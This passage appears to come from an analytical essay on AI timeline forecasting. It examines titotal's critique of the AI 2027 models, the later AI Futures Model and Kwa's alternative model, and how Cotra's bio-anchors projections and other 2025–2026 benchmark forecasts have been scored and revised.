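The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) found the reason in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal went through the code and worked out the equation for the case where doublings get faster, which the original write-up describes only in words.

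If the first doubling takes *D* months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, then *n* doublings take

*D* + 0.9*D* + 0.81*D* + … = 10*D*(1 − 0.9^*n*)

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of 10*D*, which is 45 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
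| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| 40 | 180 months | 44 months |
| Infinitely many | never | 45 months |

Solving for the horizon gives 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^−6.58 after *t* months. This goes to infinity at month 45. Beyond that, the formula gives no meaningful horizon, and when titotal calculated the value for 2030, the result was a complex number.

The 45-month limit doesn't depend on the current horizon or the required one. A Reddit user had already tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which adds about 36 doublings. That would delay the result by more than 13 years if doubling times were constant, but with shrinking doubling times, reaching a ten-year horizon takes 45 months instead of 37. In the full simulation, which mixes the growth patterns, the most likely date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the runs didn't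 use the shrinking pattern.

A more relevant test is to vary the required horizon over the range that Lifland and Jurkovic considered plausible, since no one believes that AI has a 15-nanosecond horizon. The next table does this, leaving out the speedup from AI-assisted research and the allowance for cost and speed.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
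|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

The two forecasters' disagreement about the requirement shifts the forecast date by 28 months if doubling times are constant, but by under eight months if they shrink. Lifland's 80% interval spans more than five years in the first case and about 13 months in the second. The accelerating compute curve described earlier also makes disagreement about the requirement matter less to the forecast date.

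The date depends on the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings shrink. With a required horizon of ten years and each doubling 10% shorter than the last, the wait is 37 months. Moving the first doubling time to the ends of its interval changes the wait to 21 or 74 months. If each doubling is instead 5% shorter than the last, the wait is 51 months, and if each is 15% shorter, it is 28. The doubling time is based on measurements, although they disagree. METR found seven months for 2019–2025 and three and a half from 2024 onwards. The 10%, by contrast, was a round number, and the April model gave it no uncertainty.

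### Shifting the curve

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, gives the fullest answer. It accepts the algebra but argues that the nanosecond test changes only one of the two inputs it should change. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, the doubling time depends on the horizon rather than the date. Someone who lowers the current horizon should therefore also lengthen the current doubling time, so that it falls to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

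Suppose the current horizon were ten doublings lower, at about 0.9 seconds instead of 15 minutes. If the first doubling still took 4.5 months, as the Reddit user assumed, a ten-year horizon would arrive only five months later. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, the first doubling would take 12.9 months and the horizon would take seven years to reach 15 minutes, so the date would depend heavily on the starting horizon.

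This answers the nanosecond test well, but it doesn't address very long required horizons. Raising the requirement from one month to 1,200 years gives no reason to change today's doubling time, so it still adds only 13 months to the forecast. For anyone who accepts the curve, the forecast remains insensitive to the required horizon.

The rule also makes the curve testable against older models, because it implies that earlier doublings were slower. GPT-3, released in mid-2020, had a time horizon of about two seconds in METR's data. The shrinking pattern, extended backwards from the release of the 15-minute model in February 2025, reaches two seconds in mid-2019, about a year too early. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months reaches it in late 2021, over a year too late. A constant seven months, METR's own long-run estimate, reaches it at the end of 2019, which is slightly closer than either.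 The AI Futures Project gives the oldest models little weight because METR measured them on a different kind of task. This is reasonable, but it leaves very few points for distinguishing between the curves.

### Reasons for expecting faster growth

Forecasters call growth superexponential when doubling times shrink. In April, Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons for expecting it. Horizons had recently been growing faster, and for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seemed a smaller step than going from one day to two. They also noted that companies now released models sooner after training. titotal replied that shorter release delays would make progress look faster than it was, and the authors withdrew that argument. By December the AI Futures Project agreed that the recent speed-up was also weak evidence.

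Its case now relies mainly on two other arguments. One is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, horizons must at some point grow faster than any exponential. METR made the same argument when it introduced the time horizon measure.

titotal didn't think an infinite horizon was reasonable, since a person given an unlimited number of years could accomplish a great deal. The AI Futures Project answered that the two sides meant different things by a horizon. If a long horizon means a task with a huge number of steps, some tasks will always be out of reach. If it only means a task that takes people a long time, an AI system needs to match people at each length, and it gets more time to work on longer tasks.

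The answer seems right for that definition, but the argument doesn't show when growth becomes faster than exponential. Time horizons could grow exponentially until shortly before AI overtakes people at everything, then shoot up. The AI Futures Project considers this conceivable but guesses that the change would show earlier. A forecast for the next few years depends on that guess.

The other argument is that short tasks mostly need specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task, while long ones depend more on planning, dividing up the work and catching mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so an AI system that learned them would get better at many at once. titotal thought the opposite was at least as likely for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones.

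Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard various doublings would be without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. When he compared the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks, his answers implied that each doubling takes 93% as much effort as the one before. When he compared the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years, they implied 70%. He chose a median of 92% for the next model, partly because 70% fitted past data poorly. The data ruled out an extreme value, but he chose among the other values mostly by intuition.

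### Six curves for one set of data

titotal showed that METR's 11 data points do little to constrain the choice of curve. Two three-parameter curves fitted them almost equally well, but the one with the AI 2027 form reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months by then. titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument for why some of the points might deserve less weight.

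| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential, with Jurkovic's median inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth that speeds up slowly, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
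| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. In Bayesian terms, the likelihoods of the curves are close enough that a forecaster's prior over curves largely decides the posterior. A 45% weight on the superexponential form is that kind of prior. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on its own blog.

Lifland replied in the comments on the critique in June 2025. He agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary, but thought that if growth was superexponential at all, titotal's slowly accelerating curve was less plausible than his own. He also argued that even if growth was not inherently superexponential, there would still be more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, provided the rest of the model was right.

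### Mistakes and corrections

titotal also objected that the model's "exponential" case wasn't exponential once it allowed for AI's help with research. The model assumes that this help multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 in 2025 and, on Lifland's estimate, would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder arrived. The code filled in the values between. When titotal ran it backwards, it gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down.

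This turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the multiplier's gain above 1, which would give a multiplier of 1.87 halfway to the milestone, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier and gave 3.06. Fixing the bug pushed the model's median forecast back by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better and the exponential curve fit the earliest ones worse. The AI Futures Project attributed the better fit to luck, since nobody had run the model backwards before publishing it.

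Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted a set of changes in May 2025. The change with the largest effect made software progress harder as it accumulates, which delayed the median of the time-horizon model by 13 months. Letting superexponential growth begin at longer horizons, instead of always at the start, added about five months. Adding uncertainty about how quickly doubling times shrink added only one month. This small effect doesn't mean the shrinkage is unimportant, because the range of values was still centred on 10%.

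Together, the May changes and the bug fix moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and described revisions of this size as normal for a young field. The revisions are also larger than most of the disagreements about inputs, so the original forecast's intervals had left out a big source of error.

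titotal found that the benchmark data had little direct effect in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, which put AI at the level of the best humans sometime in 2026, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Their 80% intervals ran from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The fit also depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2.0. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the curve levelled off almost immediately.

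The AI 2027 forecasters defended assuming a maximum score, because people had already scored above the maximum in titotal's fit. They also defended adjusting the dates by judgement, but clarified the write-up and largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no purpose. A reader who assumed that the fitted curve drove the forecast would have greatly overestimated the role of data.

Another critic, quoted in *Comments on AI 2027*, called the benchmarks-and-gaps method historically unreliable because solving a benchmark tends to reveal obstacles nobody had listed. The authors replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real work, but accepted the warning. Their model allows for unknown obstacles, with a median of five and a half months in Lifland's forecast and almost 15 in FutureSearch's.

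The AI Futures Project had also publicised the forecast with a graph that showed a superexponential curve running through METR's data, but titotal established that the curve came from neither model and that the graph left out the two oldest data points. The project apologised, and later found that the curve also had a bug. It added that the real model had predicted shorter horizons for 2025, so the new results it had compared with the graph would have looked like stronger support for short timelines if compared with that model's predictions.

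### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions based on the forecast. In physics, titotal wrote, a model should have either a strong conceptual basis or a record of matching data before anyone relies on it, and this one had neither. titotal offered no replacement and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project answered that people can't avoid acting on some view of timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is making an assumption about how long legal careers will last, even if they never put a number on it. The project thought explicit models corrected by intuition were better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a similar position, although its author had been so suspicious of the superexponential curve that they set its probability to about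 zero when trying out the code.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Lifland also said that people should avoid plans that fail badly if timelines are long. Publishing a model so that others can criticise it doesn't require anyone to trust its median. The 2025 corrections support both publishing the model and titotal's warning about relying on its result.

### The AI Futures Model

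The replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), came out at the end of December 2025. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff, and then the progress of AI research from there to superintelligence. Unlike its predecessor, it explicitly uses effective compute.

A forecaster first chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs. The model converts that horizon into effective compute by assuming that the next doubling of the horizon takes τ OOMs and that each later doubling takes *d* times as many as the one before. Together, *n* doublings take τ(1 − *d*^*n*)/(1 − *d*) OOMs above today's level, which is the same series as before with compute in place of months.

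If *d* is below 1, the requirement never exceeds τ/(1 − *d*), however long a horizon the forecaster demands. The table starts from a 15-minute horizon and, as in an earlier example, uses 0.4 OOMs for the next doubling.

| *d* | OOMs needed for a ten-year horizon | Most that any horizon could need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | no limit |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 0.92 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 3.3 | 4 |

A forecaster who sets *d* to its median value of 0.92 assumes that AI could do coding tasks of any length with five more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Cotra's distribution for transformative AI covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. The two forecasts concern different milestones, but much of the difference in width comes from *d*, which nobody can measure yet.

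The rest of the model projects effective compute. Training compute follows an assumed path, while better software comes from human researchers, AI systems that take over part of their work, and the compute available for experiments. Ideas get harder to find as software improves. After the Automated Coder arrives, the forecast depends increasingly on research taste, meaning how well AI chooses experiments and learns from them.

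The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The current doubling time comes from METR's measurements, and the estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste draws on how fast it has passed through the human range on other tasks. The horizon that an Automated Coder needs is a judgement, and *d* is mostly a judgement too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wasn't sure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed.

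### How the dates moved

With median inputs, the old time-horizon model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential. The new model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the roughly five-year gap between the old model's superexponential version and the new model.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
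| Less help from AI before the milestone, and diminishing returns to research | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |
| Revised inputs, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the change in the last row comes from horizons growing more slowly than the old inputs predicted. New measurements of the trend therefore explain roughly an eighth of the change, and most of the rest comes from revising the model's structure. The AI Futures Project said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

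Lifland also adjusted the model's median of late 2030 to an overall median of mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when the preferred model's median was 2028 and his overall median was 2030, and he thought later corrections had justified it.

### Sensitivity to the growth factor

Kokotajlo reran the new model with exponential horizon growth and his other inputs unchanged. The forecast for the Automated Coder was 2034, five years later than with his preferred superexponential trend. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030. However, he doubted that the other inputs should stay fixed, because someone who thinks horizons grow exponentially may mean something different by a long horizon and so require a different horizon for the Automated Coder.

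Thomas Kwa reported the widest published range in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), finding that changing *d* alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle the value of *d*, and built an alternative model that doesn't use them and has eight parameters instead of 33.

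In Kwa's model, the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. If *f* is that share, then

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *v* × ln(*E*/*E*₅₀)

where *E* is effective compute, *E*₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the work, and *v* sets how quickly automation spreads. Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2. The model has no superexponential growth in horizons and never reaches full automation, yet its median date for automating 99% of the research is in 2032.

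Kwa's inputs also contain a requirement prior, so this result is weaker independent support for the AI Futures Project's date than it appears. Over Kwa's range for 1/*v*, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes between 3.3 and 9.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. Kwa assumes that initially software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, which together add 1.1 OOMs a year. At that pace, 99% automation would arrive between 3 and 8.5 years after January 2026. Research later speeds up and compute growth slows, which changes these dates, but the assumed range for *v* already puts most of the probability within a decade.

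In Kwa's own sensitivity test, *v* also matters, as does how quickly software improvements get harder to find. The median moves past 2036 only if both take pessimistic values. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But Kwa described the inputs as educated guesses drawn from other timeline models and from asking around, so the models agree partly because they rely on the same people's judgments. Kwa also thought the model probably can't be tested on earlier years, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

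Measuring uplift, which is how much AI speeds up real research, may be the best way to reduce the dependence on *d*. Kokotajlo would have preferred to extrapolate uplift from the start but lacked the data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds a three-parameter uplift model to the AI Futures Model as one of three methods for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the methods, much as Cotra weighted her anchors.

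## What past outcomes and revised forecasts show about the role of evidence

Bayes factors can also be used to score rival forecasters by comparing the probabilities each assigned to what later happened. The same method works for a prior, a growth assumption or a forecast of a benchmark score. But so far, very few outcomes bear directly on the compute requirement for TAI.

### Scoring requirement priors

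If two bell-curve priors are both centred on 10^32 FLOP, with standard deviations of 4 and 8 OOMs, the narrower one gives a probability of 0.894 to no TAI by 10^27 FLOP and the wider one gives 0.734. The absence of TAI therefore favours the narrower prior by only 1.2 to 1, which would move someone from even odds between the two to 55% on the narrower one. The table shows how other outcomes would score them.

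| Outcome | Probability at width 4 | Probability at width 8 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No TAI by 10^27 | 0.894 | 0.734 | Narrower, 1.2 to 1 |
| No TAI by 10^32 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Neither |
| No TAI by 10^37 | 0.106 | 0.266 | Wider, 2.5 to 1 |
| No TAI by 10^42 | 0.006 | 0.106 | Wider, 17 to 1 |
| TAI arrives between 10^31 and 10^33 | 0.197 | 0.099 | Narrower, 2 to 1 |

The ratio of 1.2 is about the strongest support that the absence of TAI can give the narrower prior. If compute keeps growing without TAI, the odds return to even at 10^32 and then favour the wider prior. Even if TAI arrived exactly at the centre, this would favour the narrower prior by only two to one, because its density there is twice that of the wider prior.

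Forecasters can separate their views sooner if they say in advance what each implies for the next year or two. Greenblatt (2025) did something similar in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. Instead, horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, which was faster but not dramatically so. If the fast view had given an eight-hour horizon a 70% chance and the slower view had given it 5%, its absence would favour the slower view by 0.95/0.30, or about three to one. One summer's results would then distinguish these views far better than the whole history of AI distinguishes the two bell curves, although these views concern the pace of benchmark progress rather than the compute requirement.

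### Cotra's growth assumptions

Enough has happened since 2020 to check the other half of Cotra's forecast, the projection of compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI for a 2025 review of Davidson's takeoff model.

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra, 2020 | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 1.8 | 3.6 |
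| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | about 2.4 | 10.7 |

The article's text gives a combined rate of 3.6 for Cotra, but the separate rates it lists for her multiply to about 2.4. Dividing that product by the rate of algorithmic progress leaves 1.8 for physical compute.

The article attributes most of the error in Cotra's projection to algorithmic progress and describes her as close on spending and computing prices. But of the 0.65 OOMs a year missing from her projection, algorithms account for 0.36 and physical compute for 0.29, so the algorithmic error was only somewhat larger. She was fairly close on prices, since she had computing per dollar doubling every two and a half years, or growing 32% a year, and Epoch AI's dashboard shows it growing 49%. Calling her close on spending seems generous, given that the same dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year.

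Cotra had very little evidence about algorithmic progress. Her main source was the image-recognition result that Davidson also used, Hernandez and Brown's 2020 finding, based on six models, that the compute required halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress on a narrow, well-defined benchmark would overstate progress on a transformative task, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. She wrote that this adjustment left "massive room for judgment" and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year means a halving time of under eight months. According to the retrospective, the frontier improved faster because it still had many easy gains left, while researchers had already found most of those on the benchmark. Cotra therefore adjusted in the wrong direction, starting from a trend that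 was already too slow.

### The same requirement with corrected growth

Rerunning the earlier approximate version of Cotra's model with the same requirement distribution isolates the effect of these errors. That distribution has a median of about 10^35.3 FLOP, assuming 2020 algorithms. The projection starts in mid-2020 with the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3.

| Growth inputs | OOMs per year | Median date |
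|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 0.38 | 2051 |
| Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, without Cotra's adjustment | 0.49 | 2044 |
| Epoch AI's figure for physical compute only | 0.67 | 2038 |
| Epoch AI's figure for algorithms only | 0.74 | 2036 |
| Both of Epoch AI's figures | 1.03 | 2032 |

The top row is within about a year of Cotra's published median, so the approximation seems good enough for this purpose. Correcting growth brings the date forward by almost 20 years without changing the view of what TAI requires. Crox got a similar result from Davidson's more complicated model, where using Epoch AI's numbers moved the date from 2043 to 2030.

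On these figures, the largest runs now have about 10^30 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms, a level that Cotra's model projected for the mid-2030s. Excluding compute requirements below that level delays the corrected median by about a year, to 2033. The chance of TAI by 2036 rises from the original 18% to about 70%, or to just over 50% if growth halves after 2030. Measured rates of algorithmic progress also vary widely. Using Gundlach and colleagues' 2.23-fold a year instead of threefold would put the median in about 2034 before any requirements are excluded, and Ho's tenfold would put it in 2028.

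In the earlier calculation, uncertainty about growth contributed little to the spread of dates because the gap was only 5 OOMs and growth was fast. Cotra faced a gap of almost 12 OOMs and assumed slow growth. Under the same variance formula, a standard deviation of just 0.18 OOMs a year in her growth rate would have contributed as much as the whole requirement distribution, which was 5.7 OOMs wide. Cotra gave computing prices and algorithmic progress single values instead of distributions, which Hobbhahn had criticised as overconfident. Her assumed growth rate caused most of the forecast's error, and checking only whether the anchors were too wide would have missed it.

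*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. She may have, but no outcome so far shows it, because her own distribution gave about an 84% chance of seeing no TAI at today's effective compute.

The retrospective argues that evidence has ruled out one anchor, the short-horizon one, because METR's time horizons show that AI can already do tasks that take people hours. This seems to confuse METR's horizon, which concerns finished tasks, with Cotra's, which concerns training. Developers also haven't reached the anchor's median, which is 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms.

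### Why Cotra moved

Raising a probability from 20% to 50% implies a Bayes factor of 4. In her two-year update in 2022, Cotra raised her chance of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which implies a Bayes factor of about 3. She also raised her chance of TAI by 2050 from 50% to 60%, a Bayes factor of 1.5, and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

She attributed the factor of three to observations together with "logical updates from thinking more". Someone who had seen the same events without doing that thinking would have had much less reason to revise their forecast. Classifying her reasons for earlier dates helps separate the effect of the observations from that of the thinking. The table lists the reasons in her order, roughly by importance.

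| Reason for an earlier date | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research might be transformative, even without automating the rest of science | Prior: a lower milestone |
| Early transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently, so short training horizons could suffice | Prior: more weight on low requirements |
| A separate anchor for a language model scaled up to brain size | Prior: a new low anchor |
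| Useful AI would attract investment and speed up research | Model |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | New data |
| Some benchmarks moved faster than forecasters had predicted | New data |
| Computing per dollar in 2020 had been almost ten times higher than she assumed | Corrected input |

New data rank fairly low among the reasons for Cotra's revision. She had already given an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 techniques would eventually work, so two more years of success couldn't add much. Even certainty that it would work would have raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to only about 19%, assuming that TAI by then depended on those techniques. On short training horizons, she had changed her mind about whether the first transformative models would need to learn difficult new skills. She said she hadn't seen much evidence that models could learn such skills with less compute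 than she had thought.

Some data pointed to later dates. Cotra was somewhat surprised that companies weren't making more commercial use of language models. Hoffmann and colleagues had also found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's parameters, whereas Cotra had assumed it should grow with parameters to the power of 0.8. She took this to mean that a brain-sized model would need more data than she had thought. Commenters were puzzled that a more efficient way to train models could delay TAI, until one of them worked out that the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If TAI needs a model of a certain size, the finding raises the compute requirement, but if it needs a certain loss, the finding lowers it. Two forecasters who accept the same measurement can therefore update in opposite directions.

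Cotra also described pressures on her forecast that were unrelated to evidence. She had an incentive to revise only slightly, because a big revision would make her earlier judgement look worse. But most of her social circle already expected TAI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. She wasn't sure how to correct for these pressures.

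The AI Futures Project's revisions mix data and priors in a similar way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo adopted a faster measured trend and also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because a single new model impressed him.

### Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue

By January 2026 Cotra was forecasting time horizons directly. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Growth seemed to have sped up, so she guessed 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already looked much too conservative, because METR had just measured a new model at about 12 hours.

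That measurement had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November METR was using new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is close to the median Cotra had abandoned. Because the tasks changed, this isn't a clean test of either view. Still, someone who had taken the 12 hours at face value and applied the same doubling time would have expected about 80 hours by the end of the year, so the one noisy result may have justified a much smaller revision than it seemed to.

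*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including some of Todd's own, and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
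| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher in December 2024) | September 2026 |

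Todd had given the last of these a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. A rival who had said 50% would gain on Todd by a factor of seven. Such factors can't simply be multiplied together, because the questions aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between that trend and the old one. If a faster view beat a slower one by three to one on each of six questions, multiplying would give 729 to 1. But if all six misses come from that one misjudgement, the combined evidence may be worth little more than three to one.

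The result also depends on how a reviewer averages the predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, with a median of 84%. They later raised the 65% figure to about 75% as more data came in.

Todd's review also covers a prediction that most forecasters got right, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Economic impact is the outcome closest to the definition of TAI, and the one where faster AI progress has made the least visible difference so far. This is weak evidence because such effects can lag, but a TAI date revised using only the table above would leave it out.

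Several results suggest that benchmark progress overstates progress on other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

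Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar point using data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. These gaps amount to five doublings or slightly more, so real work would lag by about a year and a half if its horizons also doubled every 3.6 months. Naam argues that horizons on real work grow much more slowly and that the gap is widening, which would make the lag longer.

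Results like these can correct the trend a forecaster uses, but not the end point of that trend. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds even to an Automated Coder.

### Patel, Erdil and the evidence of November 2026

Much of the recent argument has been about whether AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues noted these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), when they moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

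Outsiders can't easily judge how strong this evidence is, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the observations behind it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the finding as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. Continued acceleration requires a feedback loop in which better models do more research, the extra labour raises total research effort, and that effort produces better models. Davidson revised the link from better models to research labour by a lot, and the link from labour to total effort by less. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of compute for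 experiments would cancel any gain from extra labour, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up needs another explanation, such as each unit of research effort producing more progress than they had thought.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a larger change. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel's reasons include new data, such as METR's finding, the speed of progress in mathematics, and Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February.

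Patel relies on an argument, though, to get from mathematics to AI research. Current systems are best at well-defined problems where persistence and wide knowledge help, and have shown little sign of inventing important new fields. Patel thinks this limits their value in mathematics more than in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding, while AI developers mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models better, and experiments can test those. Someone who accepts this argument will treat a solved Millennium Prize problem as strong evidence that automated AI research is near. Someone who thinks AI research depends on choosing the right questions will give it much less weight, and can cite METR's useless evaluations in support. They disagree about the likelihood, and further mathematical results won't resolve that.

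Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, updated less on much the same public evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel (2026) hosted, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Erdil doubts that AI could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed data, and thinks the evidence so far is too weak to give this possibility much credence.

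The gap between 20% and 50% is again a factor of four in the odds. Either the two started with different priors, or they disagree about how strongly the same observations count, and we can't tell which from their final probabilities. The predictions Erdil made for 2027, such as AI that can beat any video game on Steam, are unlikely to distinguish between their views, because Kokotajlo expects at least as much. Whether the event they disagree about happens by 2029 will be more informative. If it hasn't happened by then, the outcome will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1. If it has, the outcome will favour Kokotajlo by up to about 5 to 1, depending on how far above 50% his probability was.
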